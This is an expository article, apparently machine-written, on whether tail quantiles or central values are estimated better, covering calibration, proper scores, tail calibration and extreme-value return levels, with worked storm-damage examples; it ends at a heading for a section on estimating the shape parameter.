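# Whether forecasters and models estimate tail risks better than central tendencies

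## The question and the terms it needs

A probabilistic forecast assigns probabilities to the values that an unknown quantity might take. Weather services, central banks and insurers routinely issue such forecasts, and experts now give them in surveys about artificial intelligence. Since few readers can use a whole distribution, forecasters usually reduce it to one or two numbers, such as a middle value (the median or mean, for example) and a high value that the outcome will probably stay below. It is not obvious whether people and models estimate the middle value or the high value more reliably. Extremes ought to be harder to estimate, because a forecaster sees few extreme outcomes to learn from. But someone who has to name a bad case may think more carefully about what could go wrong than someone who only has to give a best guess.

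Designers of AI risk surveys need the answer to decide whether to ask experts for a median, a mean or a 95th percentile, and how far to trust the responses. Developers of AI models need it to decide whether an uncertain model should report a best guess, an interval or an upper bound.

### A worked example

Suppose a forecaster is predicting next year's storm damage in a region, in millions of dollars. She thinks the damage is as likely to be above 20 as below 5, and as likely to be above 100 as below 1. Her uncertainty is symmetrical in ratios, and the usual way to express this is a log-normal distribution, in which the logarithm of the damage is normally distributed.

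Her median is 10, meaning she thinks the outcome is equally likely to land above or below 10. Her mean is the average of the possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability. Both are measures of central tendency, or single middle values. A quantile, which psychologists often call a fractile, is the value that the outcome falls below with a stated probability. The median is the 50% quantile, and the 95th percentile is the value that the outcome has a 5% chance of exceeding. A tail is the part of the distribution above a high quantile or below a low one.

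For a log-normal quantity with median *m* and log standard deviation *σ*, the mean is *m* × exp(*σ*²/2) and the 95th percentile is *m* × exp(1.645*σ*). Two values of *σ* give very different forecasts around the same median:

| Log standard deviation | Median | Mean | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | about 16.5 | about 52 |
| 1.5 | 10 | about 31 | about 118 |

Two forecasters with these views would give the same median, but their 95th percentiles would differ by a factor of more than two. The mean is a measure of central tendency, but it also depends heavily on the tail. It is at about the 69th percentile of the narrower forecast and about the 77th percentile of the wider one. A respondent who gives a sensible median but misjudges the spread will therefore also get the mean wrong.

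### Calibration, coverage and sharpness

Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. The natural check on an upper quantile is its exceedance rate, the share of outcomes above it. For a 95th percentile, this should be 5%. Suppose the forecaster believes *σ* is 1 when it is 1.5. Her median is still calibrated, because half of all outcomes will exceed 10, but nearly 14% will exceed her 95th percentile of 52. Psychologists call this kind of error overprecision.

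One year's outcome can't show whether a 95th percentile is calibrated. Damage of 60 is compatible with a calibrated 95th percentile of 52, because damage should exceed that percentile one year in twenty. Even twenty forecasts are too few to tell much, since a perfectly calibrated forecaster has about a 36% chance of seeing no outcome above the 95th percentile. Medians are far easier to check because outcomes should fall above a calibrated median about half the time.

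Many studies instead report coverage, the share of intervals that contain the true value. The forecaster's 5th and 95th percentiles, roughly 1.9 and 52, form a 90% interval, which should contain nine outcomes in ten. But coverage combines the misses at both ends. If 10% of outcomes landed above 52 and none below 1.9, coverage would be exactly 90%, even though outcomes landed in the upper tail twice as often as she forecast. *Foundation Model Forecasts* (2025) makes a similar point about large pretrained time-series models, noting that an interval method can reach exactly 95% coverage and still give badly miscalibrated probabilities to tail events. The exceedance rate is therefore the better measure for readers concerned with bad outcomes in particular.

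A forecast can be well calibrated but too vague to be useful. Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery (2007), in *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness*, therefore treat sharpness, or how concentrated the forecast distribution is, as a separate property. Sharpness depends only on the forecasts, whereas calibration depends on both forecasts and outcomes. The three researchers recommend choosing the sharpest forecasts among those that are calibrated.

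### Three claims that are easy to confuse

Someone who holds that tails are "better estimated" than central tendencies might mean any of the following:

- The accuracy claim: stated tail quantiles lie closer to the correct quantiles than stated medians lie to the correct medians.
- The calibration claim: the frequencies with which outcomes pass stated tail quantiles match the stated probabilities better than they do for medians.
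- The elicitation claim: asking people or models about the tails improves the rest of their forecast.

The accuracy claim can fail while the calibration claim holds. A simulation by Gneiting and colleagues can illustrate this. On each occasion, a number *μ*, representing the current weather, comes from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. The outcome then comes from a normal distribution with mean *μ* and variance 1. An ideal forecaster knows *μ* and states the correct distribution every time. A "climatological" forecaster ignores *μ* and always states the long-run distribution of outcomes, which is normal with mean 0 and variance 2.

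Her 95th percentile is always about 2.33, and over many occasions 5% of outcomes exceed it, so it is perfectly calibrated. But the correct 95th percentile on any given day is *μ* + 1.645, and her fixed figure differs from it by about 1.2 on average (as a root mean square). If she also always states a median of 0.5 instead of 0, only 36% of outcomes exceed it, so her median is miscalibrated, but it differs from the correct median by only about 1.1. Her tail quantile is therefore better calibrated than her median but less accurate.

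Researchers can observe the outcome but not the correct quantile, so direct evidence on the accuracy claim is hard to find outside simulations. They can use most records of real forecasts to test calibration instead.

The elicitation claim is about the effect of asking a question, so a record of stated quantiles cannot settle it, however long the record is. The storm forecaster might give a 95th percentile that is much too low when asked for a bad case, but thinking about bad years might still move her median closer to the truth. Another forecaster might give excellent tail quantiles and the same median he would have given without being asked about the tails. Testing the claim requires comparing people who answered questions about the tails with similar people who did not.

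### High quantiles and the probabilities of rare events

A question about a tail can fix a probability and ask for a value, such as the level of damage that has a 5% chance of being exceeded, or fix a value and ask for a probability, such as the chance of damage above 100. Both answers come from the same distribution, so a perfectly coherent forecaster could work out either from the other, but errors look quite different in the two forms. In the storm example, raising *σ* from 1 to 1.5 multiplies the 95th percentile by a little more than two, but it multiplies the chance of damage above 100 by nearly six, from about 1.1% to about 6.2%.

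AI forecasting uses both forms, sometimes in one survey. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports probabilities of catastrophes alongside quantiles of future cybercrime losses. People's answers can depend on the form. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), Grace, Stewart and colleagues found that researchers put an even chance of machines outperforming humans at every task 17 years away when they named years for fixed probabilities, and 34 years away when they named probabilities for fixed years. The survey could not establish which form was more accurate. Good calibration in one form is therefore weak evidence of good calibration in the other.

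*The Psychometric Properties of Probability and Quantile Forecasts* directly compares the two formats, using 1,147 participants and 36 questions about continuous quantities. Participants stated quantiles at five fixed probabilities, from 5% to 95%, and also gave probabilities for five ranges of values chosen in advance. Accuracy was considerably more consistent from question to question in the quantile format, so fewer questions were enough to tell skilled forecasters from unskilled ones. The quantile format also produced more errors and more signs that participants had not understood the task. The consistency result is about measuring skill, and a format can rank forecasters reliably even if all of them state quantiles that are too low.

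Neither form measures how bad outcomes are beyond the threshold. Taleb (2019), in *On the Statistical Differences between Binary Forecasts and Real World Payoffs*, points out that a person can overestimate the probability of an extreme event and still underestimate the expected loss from it. In the storm example with *σ* = 1.5, the correct chance of damage above 100 is 6.2%. Suppose a forecaster puts it at 10% but assumes that every such event causes damage of exactly 100. He expects these events to add 10 to average annual damage. They actually add about 15, because damage averages about 240 in the years it exceeds 100. Taleb also dismisses calibration in probabilities as an academic exercise outside narrow bets. That seems too strong, since some decisions depend on whether an event happens at all. But his objection is fair when someone treats a calibrated probability, or a 95th percentile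 alone, as a calibrated estimate of harm.

A stricter standard, tail calibration, addresses this gap. *Tail calibration of probabilistic forecasts* (Allen, Koh and colleagues, 2024) splits it into two requirements that must both hold as the threshold rises. The forecaster must correctly estimate the chance that the outcome exceeds the threshold, and the distribution of the excess when it does. The paper's "misinformed" forecaster meets only the first requirement. In this example, the scale of the outcome varies from occasion to occasion, and the forecaster, who doesn't know the current scale, guesses one at random from the correct long-run distribution. On average, the forecaster gives the right chance of exceeding any threshold. But very large outcomes occur mostly when the true scale is large, and the forecaster's guesses are no larger than usual on those occasions, so the forecaster badly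 underestimates the excess.

### How pooling misleads

The misinformed forecaster looks right on average because the average covers occasions that differ from one another. The same problem affects ordinary quantiles whenever an analyst combines forecasts on different topics. Suppose a forecaster states a median of 10 and a 95th percentile of 63 on two topics, with equal numbers of questions on each. The median outcome is actually about 16.5 on one topic and about 6 on the other, with a log standard deviation of 1 on both. Her forecasts are therefore too low on the first topic and too high on the second. About 9% of outcomes exceed her 95th percentile on the first topic and about 1% on the second, which makes 5% overall, so her 95th percentile looks correct when the topics are combined. Her median does too, because 69% of outcomes exceed it on the first topic and 31% on the second, which makes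 50% overall.

Gneiting and colleagues built several forecasters of this kind. In the most instructive, which they credit to the meteorologist Thomas Hamill, one of three students is chosen at random to make each forecast. One student leans high, one leans low, and one states too wide a distribution. Across all their forecasts, the observed frequencies differ from the stated probabilities by no more than about a third of a percentage point. Statisticians therefore distinguish unconditional calibration, which holds over the whole pool, from conditional versions that must also hold within groups of similar forecasts. *Hierarchies of Calibration* (2026) states that, for quantiles, conditional calibration implies unconditional calibration but not the reverse.

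Real AI forecasts show the same pattern. In 2023 the grantmaker Open Philanthropy published an analysis of 69 resolved questions about AI progress from Metaculus, a forecasting platform. The analysis measured where each outcome fell in the distribution Metaculus had forecast, on a scale from 0 to 1. If forecasts are calibrated, these positions should be spread evenly, and a statistical test across all the questions detected no departure from an even spread. But when the questions were split by category, the analysis showed that forecasters had expected too little progress on AI benchmarks and too much growth in computing power and in the number of research papers.

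Pooling topics affects the median and the tails differently. If the forecaster with two topics had stated a 95th percentile of 52 instead of 63, her pooled median would still look perfect, but about 7% of all outcomes would exceed her 95th percentile. Opposite errors of equal size cancel at the median but leave too many outcomes in the tail, unless the stated distribution is wide enough to absorb them. A pooled record with good medians and poor tails may therefore come from a forecaster who misplaced the centre on every topic. Separating the topics would expose this, but would leave few questions in each. Sixty-nine questions in four categories average about 17 per category, so fewer than one outcome per category would be expected to exceed a calibrated 95th percentile.

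## How forecasts of quantiles, medians and means are scored

Counting exceedances shows how often outcomes pass a stated quantile, but not how far they pass it. Analysts who compare forecasters therefore usually add a scoring function, which turns each forecast and its outcome into a penalty. The forecaster with the lowest average penalty ranks first. This ranking is meaningful only if forecasters can expect to get the lowest average penalty by reporting what they believe. Statisticians call such scores proper. A score that is proper for medians is generally not proper for means or high quantiles, so each kind of forecast needs its own score.

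### One forecast under four scores

The storm forecaster who believes *σ* is 1 states a median of 10, a mean of 16.5, and 5th and 95th percentiles of 1.9 and 52. Four standard scores apply to these numbers:

- Absolute error, for the median, is the distance between the forecast and the outcome.
- Squared error, for the mean, is the square of that distance.
- Pinball loss, for a quantile, is the distance multiplied by a weight that depends on which side the outcome falls. For a 95th percentile, the weight is 0.95 if the outcome is above it and 0.05 if the outcome is below.
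- The interval score, for a pair of quantiles, is the width of the interval plus a penalty for outcomes outside it. The penalty is the distance to the nearer end multiplied by 2/*α*, where *α* is the share of outcomes that should fall outside. For a 90% interval the multiplier is 20.

| Forecast | Score | Penalty if damage is 20 | Penalty if damage is 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median of 10 | Absolute error | 10 | 50 |
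| Mean of 16.5 | Squared error | about 12 | about 1,892 |
| 95th percentile of 52 | Pinball loss | 1.6 | 7.6 |
| 90% interval from 1.9 to 52 | Interval score | 50.1 | 210.1 |

The unequal weights make the pinball loss suitable for a high quantile. If a forecaster raises her 95th percentile by one unit, this adds 0.05 to her loss when the outcome is below it and subtracts 0.95 when the outcome is above it. Raising it reduces her expected loss as long as she thinks the chance of an outcome above it is more than 5%, so her best answer is the true 95th percentile of her beliefs. With equal weights, the same reasoning leads to the median. Squared error leads to the mean because it penalizes large misses disproportionately, which pulls the best answer towards rare large outcomes.

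The interval score for a 90% interval is 20 times the sum of the pinball losses at its two ends. *Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format* (Bracher, Ray and colleagues, 2020) describes how to combine several intervals and a median into one weighted interval score. The COVID-19 Forecast Hub, which collected forecasts of deaths and hospitalisations in the United States, asked teams for a median and 11 intervals.

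Proper scores can still rank forecasters differently when an outcome lands far into the tail. In an example from Bracher and colleagues, the outcome is 190, one forecaster's 95th percentile is 118 and the other's is 128. The weighted interval score is better for the second forecaster, whose quantiles were generally closer to the outcome. The logarithmic score, which depends only on the probability assigned to the exact outcome, is better for the first, whose distribution was more spread out. If the outcome were the number of hospital beds needed, the forecast with the higher 95th percentile would have led to better preparation.

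A score that doesn't match the quantity being forecast can rank a worse forecaster higher. Gneiting (2009), in *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts*, simulated a volatile asset whose value is usually small and occasionally large. A "statistician" who knew the process always stated the correct mean, while a "pessimist" stated 0.05 every day. The pessimist had the lower average absolute error, 0.96 against 0.97, because the median minimizes expected absolute error, and the median here was less than half the mean. A forecaster who knew the process and stated the median scored 0.86. In a similar example with five forecasters in *Evaluating time-to-event forecasts under fixed-horizon right-censoring* (2026), scoring their means by absolute error reversed the order of the best two.

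A survey that asks experts only for a "best guess" can't be scored fairly, because some may give a mean, others a median, and others a cautious high or low quantile. Gneiting recommends that anyone requesting forecasts either name the quantity they want or say in advance how they will score the forecasts.

Even with the right scores, a lower loss at the 95th percentile than at the median is no evidence that a forecaster estimates the tail better, because the expected losses can differ even when both estimates are perfect. If the storm forecaster's whole distribution is correct, her expected pinball loss is about 5.6 at the median and about 3.5 at the 95th percentile. For a normal distribution, the expected loss at the median is nearly four times the loss at the 95th percentile.

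Pinball loss also increases little when a forecast of a tail quantile is far off. If *σ* is really 1.5, the correct 95th percentile is 118 and its expected loss is about 12.1. A forecast of 52, less than half the correct value, raises the expected loss by only 18%, to about 14.2.

### Why a mean is harder to check than a quantile

The exceedance rate is a simple check on a 95th percentile because the correct rate is 5% whatever the shape of the distribution. *Tail Risk Analysis for Financial Time Series* (2024) describes the standard test, which compares how likely the record would be at a 5% rate with how likely it would be at the observed rate. With 100 forecasts, ten exceedances are enough to reject a 5% rate at the usual significance level, but nine are not. A companion test checks whether exceedances cluster in time, for example by occurring repeatedly during a volatile period and almost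 never at other times.

No such test exists for a mean, because the share of outcomes above a correct mean depends on the shape of the distribution. In the storm example, it is 31% when *σ* is 1 and 23% when *σ* is 1.5. The analyst has to compare the average outcome with the average stated mean, and a few extremes can dominate the average outcome. When *σ* is 1.5, the highest 5% of outcomes account for about 44% of the mean. A twenty-year record has a 36% chance of containing none of these outcomes, and in that case the expected average of the record is about 18. A forecaster who correctly stated a mean of 31 would then appear to have overestimated damage by about 70%.

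More data helps, but data alone cannot always show that a forecast of the mean is wrong. *Finite-sample nonparametric mean tests* (2026) restates a 1956 result by Bahadur and Savage. If nothing is known about a distribution except that its mean is finite, a test of the mean with a 5% false-alarm rate has at most a 5% chance of detecting an error, however large the error is. This is no better than ignoring the data and rejecting one forecast in twenty at random, because a tiny probability of an enormous outcome can change the mean greatly while almost never showing up in a sample.

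Assumptions about the range or the tail can get around this result. Storm damage can't be negative, for example, so a record can establish a lower limit on mean damage. An upper limit requires a further assumption about how large losses can be. *A More Robust t-Test* (2020) assumes that the tails approximately follow a shape from extreme-value theory. Checking a mean can therefore depend more on assumptions about the tail than checking a 95th percentile does.

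### How many forecasts a tail test needs

Even the simple exceedance test needs far more data than most forecasting records contain. If outcomes exceed a forecaster's 95th percentile 10% of the time instead of 5%, there is still a 12% chance of seeing no exceedance in twenty forecasts, compared with 36% for a calibrated forecaster. Twenty forecasts without an exceedance are therefore weak evidence even against a serious error.

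The usual way to plan a test is to choose how often it may wrongly reject a calibrated forecaster (here 5%) and how often it should detect a given error (here 80%). For a calibrated rate *p*₀ and an actual rate *p*₁, the approximate number of independent forecasts is

*n* = [1.96√(*p*₀(1 − *p*₀)) + 0.84√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁))]² / (*p*₁ − *p*₀)².

| Stated quantile | Share of outcomes above it if calibrated | Actual share | Forecasts needed |
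|---|---|---|---|
| 95th percentile | 5% | 10% | about 185 |
| 99th percentile | 1% | 2% | about 980 |
| Median | 50% | 64.2% | about 95 |
| Median | 50% | 60.7% | about 170 |
| Median | 50% | 55% | about 780 |

The 64.2% row shows the effect at the median when a forecaster places a whole normal distribution too low, by just enough to double the exceedance rate of her 95th percentile. Detecting her mistake would take about 95 forecasts at the median, compared with 185 at the 95th percentile. The 60.7% row does the same for the 99th percentile, where detection would take nearly six times as many forecasts as at the median. An error that shifts the whole distribution is thus easier to find in the middle. But if her median is right and only the spread is wrong, testing the median will never reveal the error.

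The table also shows that "better calibrated" depends on how one measures the error. An exceedance rate of 10% for a 95th percentile and one of 55% for a median are equally miscalibrated in percentage points, since both are five points too high. But the tail error means that bad outcomes occur twice as often as the forecaster said, which matters much more to an insurer or a flood planner than a slightly low median. Comparisons between tails and medians should therefore report the ratio of actual to stated frequencies as well as the difference in percentage points.

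Tail tests need a lot of data even in finance, which has much longer records than most fields. Banks use value-at-risk, a high quantile of losses, and expected shortfall, the average loss beyond that quantile. *On E-Backtesting* (2026) simulated tests of both for losses with extreme-value tails. When the stated figures were only 0.6 times the true ones, detecting the error took about 3,000 to 5,000 observations in most of the settings examined, or roughly 12 to 20 years of daily trading data.

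All these calculations assume that each forecast is an independent test. But one bad storm season could push damage above the 95th percentile in most regions at once, so twenty regional forecasts for the same season don't provide twenty independent tests.

### The forecaster's dilemma

*Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) shows that judging forecasters only on the occasions when an extreme occurred can favour bad forecasters over good ones. In the paper's simulation, outcomes have a long-run average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and part of the variation is predictable. A "perfect" forecaster uses all the predictable information. An "unconditional" forecaster ignores it and always states the long-run distribution. An "extremist" has the same information as the perfect forecaster but adds 2.5 to every forecast.

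| Forecaster | Mean absolute error, all cases | Mean absolute error, highest 5% of outcomes | Threshold-weighted score, all cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 0.64 | 1.35 | 0.018 |
| Unconditional | 0.80 | 2.04 | 0.019 |
| Extremist | 2.51 | 1.16 | 0.575 |

The extremist is by far the worst forecaster overall but the best on the highest 5% of outcomes, because extreme outcomes are partly due to unpredictable chance. When the outcome is 2, the perfect forecaster's median averages only 0.67, so her forecasts look too low even though they made the best possible use of what she knew. Someone who expects to be evaluated only after extremes does best by forecasting as if an extreme were certain, because false alarms are not scored. The problem is worst when outcomes are hard to predict, and it disappears in the simulation when the available information explains most of the variation.

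The same bias can arise in business reviews. *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) gives the example of a shop that runs out of strawberries by midday and then asks whether anyone predicted the demand. If the shop reviews only the days when it sells out, calibrated forecasts will look too low.

Lerch and colleagues also found the effect in forecasts of the US economy from 1985 to 2011. They compared four statistical models, and the one that forecast GDP growth best over all quarters did worse than a simpler model when they scored only the weakest tenth of quarters. When they scored only quarters of high inflation, all four models seemed to predict inflation a year ahead better than inflation in the current quarter, which is implausible. They also cite Denrell and Fang, who found that forecasters in the Wall Street Journal's survey of economists who did well on extreme outcomes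 tended to do worse overall.

Selecting cases by the forecast avoids this bias. An analyst who examines every case in which a forecaster gave a high chance of an extreme will include the false alarms.

### Threshold-weighted scores and their limits

To emphasise the tail without discarding cases, statisticians adapt a proper score for whole distributions, the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS). For every possible threshold *z*, it takes the forecast probability *F*(*z*) that the outcome *y* will be at or below *z*. It subtracts 1 if the outcome was at or below *z* and 0 otherwise, squares the result, and adds up over all thresholds:

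CRPS = ∫ (*F*(*z*) − 1{*y* ≤ *z*})² d*z*.

A threshold-weighted CRPS gives more weight to some thresholds, for example by counting only those above a high level. The average still includes every occasion, so a forecaster who always predicts disaster scores poorly on calm days. This restores the correct order in the simulation (last column of the table).

With short records, however, these weighted scores can reward forecasters for underestimating tail risk. If no outcome reaches the chosen threshold, the forecaster who put the least probability above it gets the best score. Lerch and colleagues tested this with samples of 100 outcomes from a heavy-tailed distribution, comparing a forecast whose tail was partly right with one whose tail was much too light. As they raised the threshold, the better forecast won their tests less and less often, and under two of the three weighted scores the worse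 forecast won more often. In their other simulations, weighted scores were generally no better than ordinary ones at distinguishing between forecasts.

Brehmer and Strokorb (2019) prove in *Why scoring functions cannot assess tail properties* that part of this problem would remain even with unlimited data. They mix a small share *λ* of a heavier-tailed distribution into the true one. Under any proper score, the loss in expected score is at most *λ*/(1 − *λ*) times a fixed number, so it shrinks towards zero as *λ* does. But however small *λ* is, the heavier distribution accounts for nearly all the probability above a high enough level. Two forecasts can therefore have almost identical expected scores and very different tails. Their work also implies that no score can make the true value of the shape parameter, the number that sets how heavy an extreme-value tail is, the unique best answer.

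The theorem concerns behaviour in the far tail. The pinball loss is still a proper score for a 95th percentile, and Brehmer and Strokorb note that high quantiles are easier to evaluate. Expected shortfall is an intermediate case, because it has a proper score only when the forecaster also states the matching quantile.

### Tail calibration in practice

Because scores are poor at detecting errors in the tail, Allen and colleagues check the two parts of tail calibration directly, at increasingly high thresholds *t*. For the first part they use the occurrence ratio, which is the actual frequency of outcomes above *t* divided by the average forecast probability and should approach 1. For the second part, severity, they take each outcome above *t* and find its position in the forecast distribution of values above *t*:

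*Z* = (*F*(*Y*) − *F*(*t*)) / (1 − *F*(*t*)).

These positions should be spread evenly between 0 and 1. Peaks-over-threshold models in extreme-value theory split the tail in the same way.

The storm forecaster who believes *σ* is 1 when it is 1.5 fails both parts. At a threshold of 100, her occurrence ratio is nearly 6. Her forecast also implies that outcomes above 100 have a median of about 128, but 71% of them are higher than that.

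A forecaster can pass the ordinary test of calibration and still overestimate the chance of exceeding a high threshold. In an example from Allen and colleagues, the outcome is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. On a randomly chosen half of occasions, the forecaster says it is equally likely to be anywhere between −1 and 1, and on the other half, anywhere between 0 and 2. Her 95th percentile is therefore 0.9 half the time, when 10% of outcomes exceed it, and 1.9 the other half, when none do. Overall, exactly 5% of outcomes exceed it, and the errors cancel in the same way at every other quantile. But across all occasions, outcomes exceed 0.9 10% of the time, while her average forecast probability of this is 30%. As the threshold approaches 1, the actual frequency falls to zero while her average forecast probability stays above 25%.

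Allen and colleagues found a similar failure in 81,548 one-day rainfall forecasts from 112 stations in central Europe. They corrected a weather model's output in two ways, with a logistic distribution and with a distribution from extreme-value theory. Both versions were well calibrated overall, and the logistic version had a CRPS about 1% better. But its tail was much too light, so someone choosing by CRPS would have picked the less reliable forecast of heavy rain.

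The extreme-value version did much better in the tail, but tests at the 5% level still rejected its severity forecasts at thresholds of 5 and 10 mm and its exceedance frequency at 15 mm. With this many forecasts, the tests can detect even small errors. They also treated the forecasts as independent, which is doubtful for neighbouring stations on the same day.

### Training models for tail calibration

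Developers usually train forecasting models by minimising an ordinary score, which may leave the tail poorly calibrated. In *Enforcing tail calibration when training probabilistic forecast models*, Wessel, Schillinger and colleagues (2025) studied this problem using three-day wind forecasts for 124 weather stations, focusing mostly on speeds above 12.5 metres per second, roughly the 97.5th percentile. They used a simple statistical model, a neural network that outputs a fixed type of distribution, and a generative neural network that samples possible outcomes.

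Each kind of neural network was trained 100 times with the CRPS, changing only the random elements of training. Overall accuracy and calibration barely varied between runs, but tail calibration varied widely. Some runs of the fixed-distribution network had reasonably calibrated tails, while others had badly calibrated ones, and the ordinary score gave almost no indication of which runs had the better tails.

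The team then added either a direct penalty for tail miscalibration or a threshold-weighted CRPS to the training objective. The table shows how results on unseen data changed relative to ordinary training.

| Model | Added term | Tail miscalibration | Overall miscalibration | CRPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple statistical model | Tail penalty | 65% lower | 187% higher | 4.8% worse |
| Simple statistical model | Weighted CRPS | 45% lower | 14% higher | 0.1% worse |
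| Fixed-distribution network | Tail penalty | 2% lower | 16% higher | 0.1% worse |
| Fixed-distribution network | Weighted CRPS | 49% lower | 10% lower | 0.1% worse |
| Generative network | Tail penalty | 57% lower | 42% higher | 1.0% worse |
| Generative network | Weighted CRPS | 49% lower | 1% lower | 0.2% worse |

The direct penalty improved the tail most for two of the models, but it made overall calibration worse for all three. The simple model's overall miscalibration rose by 187%, which looks worse than it is because the starting value was small. In absolute terms, its tail improved by more than its overall calibration deteriorated. The weighted CRPS looks like the better choice, since it removed nearly half of the tail miscalibration in every model with little loss of overall accuracy.

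Improving overall calibration did not reliably improve calibration in the tail. When Wessel and colleagues penalised overall miscalibration instead, the fixed-distribution network became 41% better calibrated overall but 59% worse in the tail. Such trade-offs arise because the models can't represent the true distribution exactly, so some errors remain after training. A model that could represent it would learn it under any of these objectives, given enough data. The experiment also provides little evidence about the most damaging winds, because the team had too few observations to study higher thresholds.

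## What extreme-value theory says about estimating tails

Nobody observes the correct quantile for a real forecast, but statistical theory provides a benchmark for the accuracy claim. An analyst who draws data from a known distribution can calculate how far her estimate of each quantile is likely to be from the truth. For most familiar distributions, a high quantile is harder to estimate than the median. Whether it is also harder than the mean depends on how heavy the tail is.

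### How precisely data determine a quantile

Suppose the analyst has *n* independent observations and estimates the *p*-quantile by finding the value that a share *p* of them fall below. In large samples, the standard error of her estimate (the typical size of its random error) is approximately

√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*) / *f*(*q*),

where *f*(*q*) is the probability density at the true quantile *q*. The numerator is the random error in the share of observations below *q*. With 100 observations, it is 0.05 at the median and only about 0.022 at the 95th percentile. Dividing by the density converts this error in the share into an error in the value. Observations in a thin tail lie far apart, so even a small error in the share moves the estimate a long way.

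For 100 draws from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, the standard error is 0.10 for the sample mean, about 0.13 for the median, about 0.21 for the 95th percentile and about 0.37 for the 99th. Estimating the 95th percentile as precisely as the median would take nearly three times as many observations, and estimating the 99th as precisely would take nearly nine times as many.

The order reverses if the distribution stops abruptly at a limit instead of thinning out. For an outcome with uniform density between 0 and 1, the standard error with 100 observations is 0.05 at the median and 0.022 at the 95th percentile.

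### When the mean is harder to estimate than a high quantile

The mean loses its advantage when the distribution is strongly skewed. The table gives standard errors for 100 observations as a percentage of the quantity being estimated. The first three columns cover log-normal distributions like the one in the storm example. The last covers a Pareto distribution with a minimum of 1 and an exponent of 1.5, in which the share of outcomes above any value *x* beyond the minimum is *x*^−1.5.

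| Quantity | Log-normal, *σ* = 1 | Log-normal, *σ* = 1.5 | Log-normal, *σ* = 2 | Pareto, exponent 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 13% | 19% | 25% | 7% |
| Mean | 13% | 29% | 73% | infinite |
| 95th percentile | 21% | 32% | 42% | 29% |
| 99th percentile | 37% | 56% | 75% | 66% |

In every column, the median is at least as easy to estimate as anything else. But the mean goes from being as easy as the median to being much harder than the 95th percentile. The figures for the 99th percentile are rough, since a sample of 100 contains only about one observation above it.

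A Pareto distribution with a minimum of 1 and a shape parameter of 1.5 has a median of about 1.6, a mean of 3 and a 95th percentile of about 7.4. Its variance is infinite because the probability of very large outcomes falls too slowly as their size increases. About 1% of samples of 100 observations include a value above 464, which by itself adds more than 4.6 to the sample average. Most samples include no such value, and their average is too low. In large samples, about two-thirds of averages fall below the true mean, and collecting more data does not change that proportion.

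The typical error of the average shrinks with the cube root of the sample size, so reducing it tenfold takes about 1,000 times as much data. The error of any quantile shrinks with the square root, so the same improvement takes 100 times as much.

The mean can still be a better choice than the 95th percentile. With 100 Pareto observations, the sample mean usually has a smaller percentage error than the estimated 95th percentile, although its occasional errors are far larger. An insurer who has to pay every claim also needs the mean, however hard it is to estimate.

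If the exponent is 1 or less, the mean doesn't exist. With an exponent of 1, the sample average tends to rise by about 2.3 with every tenfold increase in data and never settles. Every quantile still exists, with a median of 2, a 95th percentile of 20 and a 99th of 100. Real losses have some upper limit, so their means are finite, but the mean may depend mostly on that limit. The mean is about 14.8 if losses are limited to a million and about 21.7 if they are limited to a billion, while the 95th percentile is 20 in both cases. Researchers' disagreement about forecasting under fat tails is partly about how much this matters.

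### Two theorems about extremes

The standard error formula applies only to quantiles within the range of the data. A sample of 100 is too small to estimate directly the value that only one outcome in 1,000 exceeds, so the analyst has to extrapolate. Two theorems from extreme-value theory justify particular shapes for the extrapolation.

The first theorem concerns block maxima, such as the highest river level in each year. It resembles the central limit theorem, under which averages of many independent observations tend towards a normal distribution. Suppose an analyst divides independent observations into large blocks and keeps only the highest value in each. If the distribution of these maxima settles down as the blocks grow, after suitable rescaling, it can only settle into one family, the generalized extreme-value distribution. The shape parameter *ξ* determines which of three types it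 is:

- When *ξ* is above zero, the tail is heavy and falls off as a power of the value. A Pareto tail with exponent *α* has *ξ* = 1/*α*.
- When *ξ* is zero, the tail falls off roughly exponentially. Normal and log-normal distributions belong here.
- When *ξ* is below zero, there is a maximum possible value.

The mean is finite only if *ξ* is below 1, and the variance only if it is below 1/2.

The second theorem concerns peaks over a threshold. It applies under the same conditions and covers every observation above a high threshold *u*, not just the highest in each block. The amount by which these observations exceed *u* approximately follows a generalized Pareto distribution, in which the share of excesses larger than *y* is

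(1 + *ξy*/*s*)^(−1/*ξ*),

or exp(−*y*/*s*) when *ξ* is zero. Here *s* is a scale parameter and *ξ* is the same shape parameter as before. As *Indirect Statistical Inference with Guaranteed Necessity and Sufficiency* (2025) notes, *ξ* does not depend on the block size the analyst would have chosen for the first method.

The threshold method usually makes better use of the data. If a year has several severe storms, the block method keeps only the worst one, but it also keeps the highest value from a year with no severe storms. *TailBooster* (2026), a paper on generating artificial extreme data, gives this efficiency as the reason for preferring thresholds when extremes occur sporadically.

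### Calculating a return level

To extrapolate, the analyst multiplies the share of observations above the threshold, *r*, by the share of excesses that are larger than a given size, the same split as in tail calibration. Setting the product equal to 1/*N* and solving gives the value that one outcome in *N* exceeds:

*x*_N = *u* + (*s*/*ξ*) × [(*Nr*)^*ξ* − 1],

or *u* + *s* × ln(*Nr*) when *ξ* is zero. If each observation covers one year, this is the *N*-year return level.

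Suppose the threshold is 10, the scale is 2 and 5% of outcomes exceed the threshold. For the 1-in-1,000 value, *Nr* is 50. With a shape of 0.2, 50^0.2 is about 2.19, so the value is 10 + 10 × 1.19, or about 21.9. The table shows how the answer depends on the shape.

| Value exceeded by | Shape 0 | Shape 0.2 | Shape 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 outcome in 100 | 13.2 | 13.8 | 14.5 |
| 1 outcome in 1,000 | 17.8 | 21.9 | 28.9 |
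| 1 outcome in 100,000 | 27.0 | 54.9 | 155.9 |

The shape parameter hardly matters for the 1-in-100 value, which is only a little beyond the threshold. For the 1-in-100,000 value, the highest estimate is nearly six times the lowest. The shape also determines how far outcomes go beyond each level. Outcomes above the 1-in-1,000 value exceed it by an average of 2 for a shape of 0, about 5.5 for 0.2 and about 16 for 0.4.

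### How hard it is to estimate the shape

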